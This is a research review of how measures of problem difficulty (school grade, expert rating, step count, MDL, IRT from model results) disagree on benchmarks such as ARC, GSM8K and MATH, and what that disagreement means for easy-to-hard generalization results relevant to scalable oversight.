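# Disagreement among difficulty measures and what it does to easy-to-hard generalization results

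## Easy-to-hard studies and the difficulty measures behind their splits

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a language model does on hard test problems after learning only from easy ones. To measure it, researchers split problems with known answers into an easy set and a hard set, train the model on the easy set (or show it a few easy examples in its prompt), and test it on the hard set. The split requires a difficulty measure, a rule that gives each problem a difficulty value. Researchers have used school grades, expert ratings, answer length, the number of steps in a solution, and the success rates of other models, but agreement between these measures about which problems are hard is mostly weak.

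### Why researchers train on easy problems

People often make mistakes when they label hard problems, that is, when they supply the answers a model is trained to give. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that people who have a doctorate or are studying for one make errors as often as 40% of the time on some specialised physics problems. Labels for hard problems also cost more. Hase's blog post about the paper, *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (2024), gives medicine and law as fields where data are expensive and even experts give noisy answers. If a model trained on high school questions does as well on college questions as one trained on college questions, nobody has to label the college questions. The wider problem, called scalable oversight, is how to give a model a good training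 signal when people struggle to tell whether its outputs are correct.

The same hope appears in plans to have AI agents do AI safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this research includes tasks with no clear evaluation criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so human approval is a poor training signal. One remedy they consider is to train agents on related tasks that people can supervise and rely on the training to generalize to the rest. But they point out that people cannot directly check whether the training carried over to tasks they cannot evaluate.

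Easy-to-hard studies use a stand-in for problems that are hard for people to label. They take problems with known answers, classify some as hard, and keep those out of the training data. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions where almost no amount of human effort produces a reliable label, such as unsolved scientific questions. The stand-in is therefore useful only to the extent that the problems classified as hard are also hard for people to label. Hase and colleagues list several ways a problem could be hard to label, including that it needs specialised training, that it takes people longer, or that people of similar expertise disagree about the answer. None of the measures defined below directly records how often people get a label wrong.

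### The datasets

Hase and colleagues relied mainly on difficulty values that come from people or from the text of the problem. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead took difficulty entirely from the answers of other models. The datasets in the two studies include these six:

- **ARC** is a set of 7,787 school science exam questions, mostly with four answer options. Ai2 (2018), the Allen Institute for AI, divided it into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set, the second holding the 2,590 questions that two simple algorithms both failed.
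- **MMLU** has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Hase and colleagues kept 1,746 of them, from high school and college mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science.
- **MMLU-Pro** is a more demanding version of MMLU, with 12,032 questions and up to ten answer options.
- **StrategyQA** has yes/no trivia questions that require the solver to combine several facts.
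- **GSM8K** has about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems with written solutions.
- **MATH** has competition problems sorted by level. Kordi and colleagues used 1,324 of them, all from Level 5, the hardest.

### Difficulty according to people

One ARC question is about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Its *grade level* is 3, meaning a third-grader could typically answer it. MMLU has a coarser version of this measure, with only two values, high school and college.

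An *expert rating* is an annotator's overall judgement of difficulty on a scale from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard). An annotator might well give the ball question a 1. The *Bloom cognitive skill* level, named after a taxonomy used in education, describes the kind of thinking a question requires: remembering (1), understanding (2), applying (3), analysing (4) or evaluating (5). The ball question requires the pupil to apply a rule about forces to a case, so a 3 would be reasonable, while a question that only asks for the name of a force would get a 1. The Bloom level does not measure how many people would fail a question, so a question about an obscure fact stays at level 1 however few people know it.

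### Difficulty according to the text

Text-based measures don't require a judge. *Question length* is usually a word count. For example, the ball question has 25 words, not counting its answer options. Length is used as a measure of difficulty because a longer question can involve more premises or concepts.

*Step count* is the number of reasoning steps in a reference solution, or in StrategyQA the number of facts to combine. Hase and colleagues give an example from GSM8K that they describe as having eight steps. It asks for the yearly cost of a driver who takes a man to work and back, 30 miles each way, five days a week for 50 weeks, at $2 a mile plus a $150 monthly bonus. Only five of the steps in their printed solution are calculations, and the rest restate the question, so a different convention for writing solutions would give the same problem a different difficulty.

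*Answer length* is a character count, and it depends even more on convention. For John's problem it is five characters if only the final number counts and a few hundred if the worked solution does. Hase and colleagues left the measure out for StrategyQA, where it would simply have separated the "no" answers from the "yes" answers. (They class question length, answer length and step count as human measures, since people wrote the texts.)

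### Difficulty according to models

*Minimum description length* (MDL) is a score based on how poorly models predict a problem's label. The name comes from information theory, where a label that a model predicts badly takes more bits to write down. Hase and colleagues trained four models of roughly 7 billion parameters on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples, recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct label at each training size, and averaged these probabilities. If the average were 0.3 for the ball question and 0.8 for another question, the ball question would count as harder. For prompting experiments, they used the models' confidence without any training data. Problems that these small models predict badly represent problems that people cannot label, and a much larger model then has to solve them. The score requires models that are reasonably good at the task, so Hase and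 colleagues omitted MDL from their comparison of measures on GSM8K, where the small models did too badly.

A *pass rate* is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. The attempts can be repeated tries by one model or single tries by many. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on most of their benchmarks, with up to 32 tries at each problem. A model that solved the ball question in 8 of 32 tries would have a pass rate of 25% on it. A stronger model might have a pass rate of 90% on the same question, so a pass rate depends on the model as well as the problem.

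Item response theory (IRT), a framework from educational testing, tries to separate the two. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Each solver has an ability and each problem has a difficulty. When the two are equal, the solver has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties by fitting them jointly to a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each problem and a column for each model. Kordi and colleagues took their answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. Their ARC table covers 1,170 questions and 5,611 models. They fitted each dataset separately, so a difficulty of 1 on ARC is not comparable to a difficulty of 1 on GSM8K.

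Sun and colleagues prefer IRT to a plain failure rate because difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are as well as on how many fail. *RIDE* (2025), a paper on perturbing mathematics problems, similarly objects that the plain error rate gives every model's answers equal weight. This objection has less force for the Rasch model. When every model has attempted every problem, the Rasch ranking depends only on how many models answered each problem correctly, so it matches the ranking by pass rate and only the spacing between problems changes. The two rankings can differ when different models attempted different problems, or when the formula has more parameters, such as one for how sharply a problem separates strong solvers from weak ones. Kordi and colleagues tried formulas with more parameters but returned to the simple one, partly because the most complex formula placed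 problems that no model could answer near the middle of the scale.

### From a measure to a split

An easy/hard split requires cutoffs on the difficulty measure. Hase and colleagues set them by hand for measures with a few natural levels. For word counts, character counts and MDL, they used the 30th and 70th percentiles, so the lowest 30% of problems count as easy and the highest 30% as hard.

| Dataset | Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
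|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade level | 3–5 | 6–7 | 8 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ARC | Bloom skill | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| MMLU | School level | High school | none | College |
| StrategyQA | Step count | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| GSM8K | Step count | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–11 |

Cutoffs set by hand produce groups of very different sizes. By these cutoffs, hard problems make up about 35% of the MMLU questions that Hase and colleagues used but only 16% of their GSM8K test problems. Percentile cutoffs keep the group sizes fixed, but the difficulty level that separates easy from hard then depends on the dataset.

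Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by IRT difficulty and cut it into ten equal bins, numbered from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). They trained a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the others. With ten bins, they could measure the distance between training and test difficulty much more finely than with two groups. But a bin number only ranks difficulty within its dataset. Since all their MATH problems come from Level 5, even bin 0 holds problems that people had rated in the top difficulty category.

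### How the studies score transfer

Accuracy on hard problems means little without a comparison. Hase and colleagues used two: the same model with no training examples for the task, which is the zero-shot baseline or "Unsupervised" condition, and the same model after training on hard data. From these they computed the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

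All three terms are accuracies on hard test problems. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard problems right with no examples, 58% with easy training data and 60% with hard training data. The SGR is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50), or 80%, which means that easy data gave 80% of the improvement that hard data gave.

The ratio becomes unstable when training on hard data helps little. If hard training had raised accuracy only to 52%, each percentage point of accuracy after easy training would change the SGR by 50 points. A model can also have a high SGR and still fail many hard problems, because the SGR only compares two sources of training data. Kordi and colleagues instead report the plain difference from the zero-shot baseline, which is 8 points in the first example. Under either score, the difficulty measure selects both the training problems and the test problems.

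### Comparing two measures

Grades, word counts and IRT scores have different units, so researchers compare them by rank. The Spearman correlation is 1 when two measures put the problems in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Here are five invented problems, ranked from easiest (1) to hardest (5):

| Problem | Rank by step count | Rank by IRT difficulty | Squared difference |
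|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14. For n problems without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. Measures such as grade level have many ties. Tied problems share an average rank, and the Spearman correlation is then the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.

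Kordi and colleagues refitted their IRT model on random subsets of the leaderboard's models, some as small as a quarter of the full set. The new difficulty rankings correlated with the original at 0.998 to 1.000. IRT difficulty therefore barely depends on which of these models are used to fit it, but random subsets of one leaderboard cannot show what a different population of solvers would find hard.

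In the invented example, step count makes D and E the two hardest problems, while IRT difficulty makes them C and E. Real questions can switch between easy and hard. Kordi and colleagues found the ball question, a third-grade item, in bin 9 of ARC and an eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of damming a river in bin 0. A split by grade would put the ball question in the training data and the dam question in the test, and a split by IRT difficulty would do the reverse. Both questions belong to ARC's Challenge Set, so the dataset's own split counts both as hard. Hase and colleagues reported that easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the supervision gap, while Kordi and colleagues found only limited transfer between difficulty levels. When measures disagree this much, the meaning of such results depends on whether "hard" was defined by the school curriculum or by the performance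 of several thousand other models.

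## Correlations between difficulty measures on common benchmarks

Kordi and colleagues chose the ball and dam questions because their grade level and IRT difficulty disagree. Both transfer studies also computed correlations over whole datasets, which show how typical such disagreement is. Hase and colleagues compared human-labelled difficulty, text-based measures and MDL with one another on four datasets. Kordi and colleagues compared IRT difficulty with human-labelled and text-based measures on eight. Most of the correlations are weak, though a few are around 0.5.

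### Human-labelled, text-based and MDL difficulty

Hase and colleagues computed a Spearman correlation for each pair of measures that a dataset's annotations allowed. ARC has the richest annotations. Each of its 4,521 usable questions, from both the Easy Set and the Challenge Set, has a grade level, an expert rating, a Bloom level, two length measures and an MDL score.

They published the results as heatmaps and describe the correlations as "usually fairly low". The first version of their paper also puts figures on two of the ARC results, which a later version leaves out. Expert rating and grade level have a correlation of about 0, and MDL correlates with the human measures at 0.14 at most. (Their human measures include question length and answer length.)

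The zero correlation between expert rating and grade level seems odd, since both come from people who know the school system. Hase and colleagues explain that exam writers deliberately vary difficulty within a grade. A test for any grade needs some questions that most pupils in that grade can answer and some that few can. If annotators rate a question with those pupils in mind, a rating of 3 means "hard for this grade". The two measures would then be complementary, and neither would be wrong. A set of ARC questions with the top expert rating would also contain a fair number of third-grade questions.

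Low correlations could also mean that some measures are mostly noise. To test this, Hase and colleagues gave the questions to Llama 2 70B and measured its accuracy at each level of difficulty. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for every measure except answer length on MMLU, so nearly all the measures carry some information about which questions are hard for this model.

The amount of information varies a great deal. When the prompt contained easy examples, Hase and colleagues found these accuracies on easy and hard test questions:

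| Dataset and measure | Easy questions | Hard questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade level | 93.7% | 89.7% | 4.0 points |
| ARC, expert rating | 93.9% | 88.2% | 5.7 points |
| ARC, Bloom skill | 94.7% | 85.9% | 8.8 points |
| StrategyQA, step count | 75.5% | 66.2% | 9.3 points |
| GSM8K, step count | 68.3% | 23.7% | 44.6 points |

Knowing that a GSM8K problem takes six or more steps helps a lot in predicting whether Llama 2 70B will get it wrong, but knowing that an ARC question is from the eighth grade hardly helps.

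### IRT difficulty against the other measures

Kordi and colleagues used far more models. Their difficulty scores come from the answers of 4,354 models on the dataset with the fewest and 5,870 on the one with the most. Besides ARC, GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, they looked at four further datasets:

- **BBH** (BIG-Bench Hard) has 5,250 questions from varied reasoning tasks that language models found difficult. One of the simplest asks for the value of a short expression made of "True", "False", "and" and "not".
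- **MuSR** has 756 questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries of about 1,000 words.
- **GPQA-Extended** has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.
- **IFEval** tests whether a model follows instructions, for example to rewrite a summary without using certain words.

Question length and answer length were computed for all eight datasets, and step counts for GSM8K and MATH. The ARC annotations are the ones Hase and colleagues used, plus Depth of Knowledge, a four-level scale from recall to extended thinking. Only some MMLU-Pro questions have high school or college labels.

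On ARC, all of these measures have weak positive correlations with IRT difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, most of the correlations are near zero or negative. Kordi and colleagues also plotted each question by school level and IRT bin, and found that every level has roughly the same number of questions in each bin. An eighth-grade ARC question is therefore about as likely to be in the easiest tenth as in the hardest tenth. They give figures for the following pairs:

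| Measure | Dataset | Questions | Correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 1,324 | 0.56 |
| Step count | GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 5,250 | 0.42 |
| Step count | MATH | 1,324 | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | 756 | −0.13 |
| Answer length | IFEval | under 550 | −0.14 |
| Answer length | GPQA-Extended | under 550 | −0.17 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | −0.28 |

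Most of the remaining correlations are below 0.3 in absolute value. Samples of 500 to 800 questions give a standard error of about 0.04, so the negative values are probably not due to chance, but they are too small to be very useful for ranking questions.

The highest correlation in the table, 0.56 between answer length and IRT difficulty on MATH, is also the least certain. Kordi and colleagues report it in their main text, but in an appendix caption they write that answer length "consistently shows negative correlations" and name only GSM8K step count and BBH question length as moderate positive results. Recomputing the value from their published data would settle the matter. They also replaced many of the MATH solutions with ones written by Qwen and Llama models when they prepared their training data, and they do not specify which solutions they measured for the correlation. If they measured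 the models' solutions, answer length on MATH is partly a model-derived measure, and a correlation with IRT difficulty is less surprising.

Step count does well on GSM8K and fails on MATH. Many GSM8K problems are chains of simple calculations, so each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. In competition mathematics the difficulty can lie in finding the idea. One MATH problem in bin 8 concerns the average number of cards between two jokers in a shuffled deck. Its solution is three sentences long: each card is equally likely to be above, between or below the jokers, so a third of the 52 cards end up between them. A problem in bin 5 has a longer solution, which consists of routine manipulation of an equation. (The MATH figures also cover only Level 5 problems, which can lower a correlation.)

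BBH combines many kinds of task, from one-line logical expressions to long puzzles, and Kordi and colleagues fitted all of them together. The correlation of 0.42 on BBH could therefore arise because the tasks with longer questions are harder, even if length is unrelated to difficulty within each task.

Answer length means something different in each dataset, so an average over datasets is hard to interpret. IFEval has no reference answers, so Kordi and colleagues supplied one correct answer per question, and the −0.14 is based on the length of those answers. If the measure counts the text of the correct option in multiple-choice datasets, a negative correlation could arise because test writers often make the correct option more detailed than the wrong ones, which a model can use as a clue.

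Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. This is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. The study didn't test people on the questions. School grade and length only indirectly indicate what people find hard, and on ARC the human labels disagree with each other. When two measures have zero correlation with each other, no third measure can correlate above 0.71 with both. IRT difficulty would therefore have to disagree substantially with at least one of grade level and expert rating, even if models and pupils struggled with the same questions.

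### Questions on which school level and IRT difficulty disagree

The ball question offers four options: the ball stops, slows down, speeds up in the same direction, or keeps the same speed and direction. The correct answer is that it speeds up, because the push is in the direction of motion. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both answered incorrectly, and the question is among the hardest 117 of the 1,170 ARC questions. The constant-speed option may have misled them, since it resembles the textbook statement about a moving object with no net force on it. This explanation is a guess, because Kordi and colleagues record only whether each answer was right.

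The dam question has four options: the dam prevents sediment from flowing downstream, increases the water available to farms, prevents seasonal flooding downstream, or increases the rate of water loss from a lake. The question asks for something negative, so a solver who knows little about rivers can rule out more water for farms and less flooding, which are benefits. Grade level reflects when schools teach a topic, which puts this question in the eighth-grade range. The options make it easier than that, and both models answered correctly.

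The other examples are similar. A high school question in MMLU-Pro asks for the smallest poll that gives a 2.5% margin of error at 95% confidence. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, which has to be rounded up to 1,537, and the ten options include both 1,536 and 1,537. This question is in bin 9. A GPQA-Extended question about High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering, a method of depositing thin films, is labeled postgraduate but is in bin 0. Its correct option mentions short, intense pulses, which nearly paraphrases the name.

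In each of these cases, the wording of the options seems to affect IRT difficulty at least as much as the subject matter does. School level does not depend on the options. But these examples were chosen to show disagreement, so we can't tell from them how much of the overall mismatch comes from wording.

Wrong reference answers are another possible cause, because good models' correct answers would be marked wrong, making the question appear very hard. Kordi and colleagues read through samples from the hardest bins and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K, they found five wrong labels in the hardest bin, under 4% of its problems.

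### The choice of IRT formula

The Rasch model that Kordi and colleagues settled on is also called the one-parameter or 1PL model. The alternatives they tried were a Rasch model with a fixed allowance for guessing and three larger formulas, of which the most general is the 4PL model:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* is discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong solvers from weak ones. The floor *c* is the chance that a very weak solver guesses correctly, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that a very strong solver succeeds. The Rasch model fixes *a* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1. The 2PL model lets only *a* vary, and the 3PL model lets *a* and *c* vary.

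The extra parameters gave strange results because different combinations of parameter values can fit the same answers. If no model answers a question correctly, the 4PL formula can fit this with a very high difficulty or with a ceiling *d* near zero. With the ceiling near zero, the formula predicts failure at every difficulty, so the data no longer determine the difficulty. That is probably why such questions ended up in bins 4 and 5. The guessing parameter caused a related problem. If weak models often answer a question correctly, the formula can fit it as easy, or as hard but easy to guess, and Kordi and colleagues found easy questions with artificially high difficulties.

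Using the Rasch model avoids these errors but ignores guessing. On a four-option ARC question, a model that guesses is still right about 25% of the time. The success rate falls below 25% only if models choose a wrong option more often than the right one. The Rasch model would rank such a question as harder than one about an obscure fact that leaves every model guessing. The hardest bins of multiple-choice datasets may therefore contain many questions with misleading options, like the ball question, and fewer that require rare knowledge. Those rare-knowledge questions matter more for scalable oversight, because a person who lacks the knowledge to label them would also have to guess.

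### What the stability check establishes

IRT rankings from random subsets of the models correlate at 0.998 to 1.000 with the ranking from all of them, which is expected because even the smallest subset has more than 1,000 models. If the models were independent, the share that answers a given question correctly would have a standard error of at most 1.5 percentage points. Each subset is also part of the full set, which raises the correlation further.

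The models are not independent, however. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned or merged versions of a small number of base models, and they inherit much of the base models' knowledge and errors. Suppose 20 base models have 250 descendants each, and every descendant answers exactly as its base model does. A random quarter of these 5,000 models would include about 62 from each family. Refitting on such samples would give almost the same ranking every time, even though the data would contain only 20 distinct sets of answers. The check therefore shows that the ranking has little sampling error for this population of models, but not how the ranking would change if one family were missing.

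A more demanding test would be to fit the scores on separate groups of models and compare the results. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) includes such a test for a different task, in which language models grade pupils' short answers and an IRT model estimates how difficult each answer is to grade. Difficulty estimates from two halves of the grading models agreed only moderately to strongly, while estimates of grading ability from two halves of the answers were much more stable. Grading differs from solving, so the result doesn't transfer directly to ARC or GSM8K, but it is a reason not to treat 0.998 as the general reliability of IRT difficulty.

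Kordi and colleagues have better evidence from two Qwen3 models that they had not used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest, so the order of the bins carries over to some newer models. But Qwen3 comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5 and is therefore not an independent population. Kordi and colleagues also caution that changes in model capabilities, data or evaluation practices could change the difficulty of each task.

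### Pairs of measures that neither study compared

Two measures can only be compared on questions that have both. The table shows which measures the two studies had for each main dataset, leaving out question length and answer length. The MDL scores are from Hase and colleagues and the IRT scores are from Kordi and colleagues.

| Dataset | School level | Expert rating and Bloom skill | Step count | MDL | IRT difficulty |
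|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| MMLU | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| MMLU-Pro | some questions | no | no | no | yes |
| StrategyQA | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| GSM8K | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| MATH | no | no | yes | no | yes |

No dataset with a step count also has a human label (school level, expert rating, Bloom skill or Depth of Knowledge). These studies therefore don't show whether the problems that schools teach later have more steps, even though school level and step count are both common ways to define an easy/hard split.

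Correlations with a third measure can't fill the gap. If measures A and B correlate with measure C at r₁ and r₂, the correlation between A and B must lie within this range:

r₁ × r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²))

On GSM8K, step count correlates with IRT difficulty at 0.49. If someone added grade levels to the benchmark and found that they correlated with IRT difficulty at 0.2, the correlation between grade level and step count could be anything from −0.76 to 0.95.

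MDL and IRT difficulty have also not been compared with each other. ARC has scores for both, but each study used only its own measure. Both are model-derived and correlate weakly with the human labels on ARC, but they could still rank questions differently, because MDL depends on the confidence of four small models, while IRT difficulty depends only on whether answers were right. The ARC Challenge questions that have both scores would be enough to compare the two directly.

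A third gap is that Kordi and colleagues couldn't compare MATH's competition levels with IRT difficulty, because all the MATH problems they used are from Level 5. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) partly fills this gap with MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from all five levels. Median model-derived difficulty generally rises from Level 1 to Level 5, both overall and within subjects, with exceptions that include Level 1 in geometry and Level 3 in intermediate algebra. The spread of difficulty within a level widens towards Level 5. So, at least for competition problems, the human levels broadly match the order of difficulty for models, but the level is a poor guide to how models will do on a particular hard problem.

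Neither transfer study compared any measure with the failure rate of people who had attempted the questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) sets out a useful distinction for such comparisons, between the difficulty that a model predicts for human test-takers and the difficulty that models experience when they answer. The two can correlate differently with human difficulty. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) tested both kinds of signal on questions from two American medical licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants, against the questions' empirical difficulty:

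| Signal from the model | USMLE | PANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of which of two questions is harder | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Direct rating of one question | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Uncertainty over the options when answering | 0.29 | 0.38 |

These are Spearman correlations, each from the model that did best on that signal, so they are somewhat higher than is typical across models. They are also higher than the maximum of 0.14 that Hase and colleagues found between MDL and their human measures on ARC, but the questions and signals are different. Even the best signal leaves a large part of the ranking unexplained. The uncertainty signal also comes from one model at a time, so it is not a substitute for comparing human failure rates with IRT difficulty.

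## Human and model difficulty in mathematics contests and school tests

Contest organisers and testing bodies record how well people do on each question, which lets researchers separate three things that are all called difficulty: the label an expert or institution gives a problem, how well people do on it, and how well models do on it. A label that predicts human success well can still be a poor predictor of model success.

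### Contest levels and model performance

*How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compares expert difficulty levels with model performance on two collections of contest problems. HARP has six levels and draws on four American contests, while Omni-MATH has nine levels and draws on 27 contests. Both take their levels from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a contest mathematics website with a ten-point scale for comparing competitions. The levels closely follow each contest's intended age group.

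Six models, most of them small, each attempted a random sample of 1,000 problems from each collection. For every solution, Helzerman and colleagues recorded whether the answer was right, how many tokens (word fragments) the model wrote, and the lowest probability it gave to any token it chose. A low value is a sign of uncertainty somewhere in the solution. The best of these signals have Pearson correlations, which use values rather than ranks, of about 0.35 to 0.40 with expert level.

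Their regressions show how much of the variation in level each signal accounts for on its own:

| Signal | HARP | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Length of the model's solution | 17.5% | 6.4% |
| Lowest token probability | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Length of the problem | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| All signals together | 30.2% | 18.4% |

A share of 4.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, and 17.5% to about 0.42. On Omni-MATH, a problem's length predicts its difficulty level better than whether a model solves it. This comparison somewhat understates the link between model success and level, because one right or wrong answer is a noisy signal. A pass rate over many attempts would probably correlate more strongly with level.

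The levels may also mean different things in the two collections. Helzerman and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to predict a problem's level from its text and a human solution. It predicted the exact level for 42% to 57% of problems from the collection it was trained on, but only 29% to 37% from the other. Either the same level describes different kinds of problem in HARP and Omni-MATH, or ModernBERT learned to recognise particular contests rather than difficulty.

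### Human scores in the Putnam competition

The Putnam is an annual mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Helzerman and colleagues collected 360 of its problems, all at AoPS levels 7, 8 or 9, along with contestants' scores. Human scores have a correlation of −0.80 with level. For the same six models, solution length and lowest token probability have correlations with level below 0.10 in absolute value. Human accuracy falls from level 7 to level 9, while each model's accuracy stays roughly constant.

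Having only three levels tends to lower correlations, but this can't explain the contrast, since the human scores cover the same levels. Noise in single answers can't explain it either, because the models' average accuracy is also flat.

The 0.80 correlation should be read with some caution, however, because Helzerman and colleagues attribute the levels to AoPS without explaining how AoPS rates individual Putnam problems. The competition has two sessions of six problems, arranged roughly from easiest to hardest, so the simplest way to assign three levels would be by position. If AoPS does this, the correlation mostly shows that the organisers order their problems well. Position could also affect the scores directly, because contestants with limited time tend to start with the early problems. Comparing the levels with the problem numbers would show whether the levels follow position.

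Model accuracy may be flat because these models solve few Putnam problems at any level, which leaves little room for a decline. Grading errors may also contribute. Another model, Omni-Judge, checked the answers, and its verdicts match those of human graders 86% of the time. Many Putnam problems ask for a proof, which is harder to check than a final answer, so some answers recorded as correct may be wrong.

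Splitting these problems into easy and hard by level would separate those contestants find easy from those they find hard, but the two groups would be almost equally difficult for the six models. Expert labels do not always predict human success this well. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* cites earlier evidence that expert judgements align only weakly with difficulty estimated from test-takers' answers. Contest organisers may do better because they choose and order problems for a population they know well.

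### Problem length and solution length

Longer problems and longer model solutions both tend to come from higher levels, but Helzerman and colleagues found little correlation between the two lengths (0.10 on HARP and 0.15 on Omni-MATH). A problem can be short but require a long argument, or long because it describes a complicated situation that leads to a simple calculation. Splitting by problem length would therefore put largely different problems in the hard set than splitting by solution length, even if each length had some relation to expert level.

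Solution length also depends on the solver. Helzerman and colleagues give the example of a calculus student who knows the rules for derivatives and needs fewer steps than a beginner who knows only the limit definition. A reasoning model, which is trained to reason at length before answering, may take several steps to check 9 + 10. None of the six models is a reasoning model, so the results don't show whether the length of such a model's work corresponds to human effort.

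### Correlations over problems and over levels

*RIDE* compares difficulty levels with the results of many more models. It tested 35 models on 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and their accuracy ranged from 13% to 95%. DeepMath's levels follow the AoPS scale. *RIDE* calls them human-rated, but it also describes methods in which language models assign AoPS ratings, and DeepMath's levels may come from such a method. If so, they are a model's estimates of human difficulty.

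The first calculation is a Spearman correlation between level and model-derived difficulty over the 2,000 individual problems:

| Model-derived difficulty | Correlation with level |
|---|---|
| Error rate of the 35 models | 0.336 |
| IRT difficulty from the 35 models | 0.336 |
| IRT difficulty with 400 artificial respondents added | 0.342 |
| IRT difficulty from the 11 Qwen models only | 0.284 |

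The artificial respondents, whose answers a program generated from patterns in the real answers, make almost no difference to the results. Error rate and IRT difficulty also give nearly identical results, as expected with a Rasch model.

The lower figure for the Qwen models could mean that different problems are difficult for one family of models. *RIDE* attributes it to the small number of models. With 11 models, the number of correct answers to a problem can take only 12 values, from 0 to 11, which leaves many of the 2,000 problems tied. Repeating the calculation with 11 models from different families would distinguish between these explanations.

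*RIDE* also reports a correlation of −0.52 between level and accuracy. It groups the 2,000 problems by level, averages the 35 models' accuracy at each level, and correlates the levels with these averages. The result is negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises, whereas the first calculation compared two measures of difficulty.

The second calculation has very few data points. *RIDE* also gives a Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs are in the expected order. Its value of −0.511 fits exactly ten levels, which make 45 pairs. The higher level has lower accuracy in 34 of those pairs and higher accuracy in 11.

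Averaging removes the variation within each level, so it often produces a much stronger correlation than individual problems do. Here the order is still wrong for about a quarter of the pairs of levels. Some levels may contain only a few problems, but each counts as much as a level with hundreds. Ten unrelated pairs of numbers would also give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in eight. The figure of 0.34 is much more precise, with a standard error of about 0.02, and more relevant to an easy/hard split, which has to classify individual problems.

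### Models' estimates of student difficulty and their own errors

Researchers could estimate human difficulty without testing people by asking a model how hard a question would be for students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* compared two difficulty measures from 21 models with student difficulty on four tests. For the first, the models saw each question with its correct answer and estimated how hard it would be for students. For the second, the models answered the questions themselves, and a Rasch model converted their right and wrong answers into an IRT difficulty for each question.

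The medical questions come from the USMLE, and more than 300 medical students had answered each one. The Cambridge test covers English reading comprehension and also has a continuous difficulty score based on test-takers' answers. The two SAT tests, used for college admission in the United States, have only the labels easy, medium and hard. The table gives Spearman correlations with student difficulty:

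| Test | Questions | Average model's estimates | Best model's estimates | IRT difficulty from models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| SAT Math | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Averaged over the four tests, the correlation with student difficulty is 0.28 for both the typical model's estimates and the IRT difficulty, which is based on the models' own errors. The paper's conclusion that these errors match student difficulty even less well than the estimates do is therefore true only in comparison with the better models, such as GPT-4.1, whose estimates reach 0.44. More capable models were not always better at estimating, as GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

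The IRT correlation on the USMLE is low because most of the questions were too easy for the models. On about 76% of all questions, and on 70% of the third that students found hardest, roughly nine in ten models answered correctly. When almost every model solves a question, the few remaining errors give little information about its difficulty. The value of 0.13 therefore doesn't show that models and students struggle with different parts of medicine. SAT Math has the same problem to a lesser degree, with about 55% of its questions this easy for the models.

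The mismatch goes almost entirely in one direction. In the study, questions that were among the easiest third for students but that most models failed made up at most 1.3% of any of the four tests. The ARC question about the rolling ball would belong to this rare type if third-graders do find it easy.

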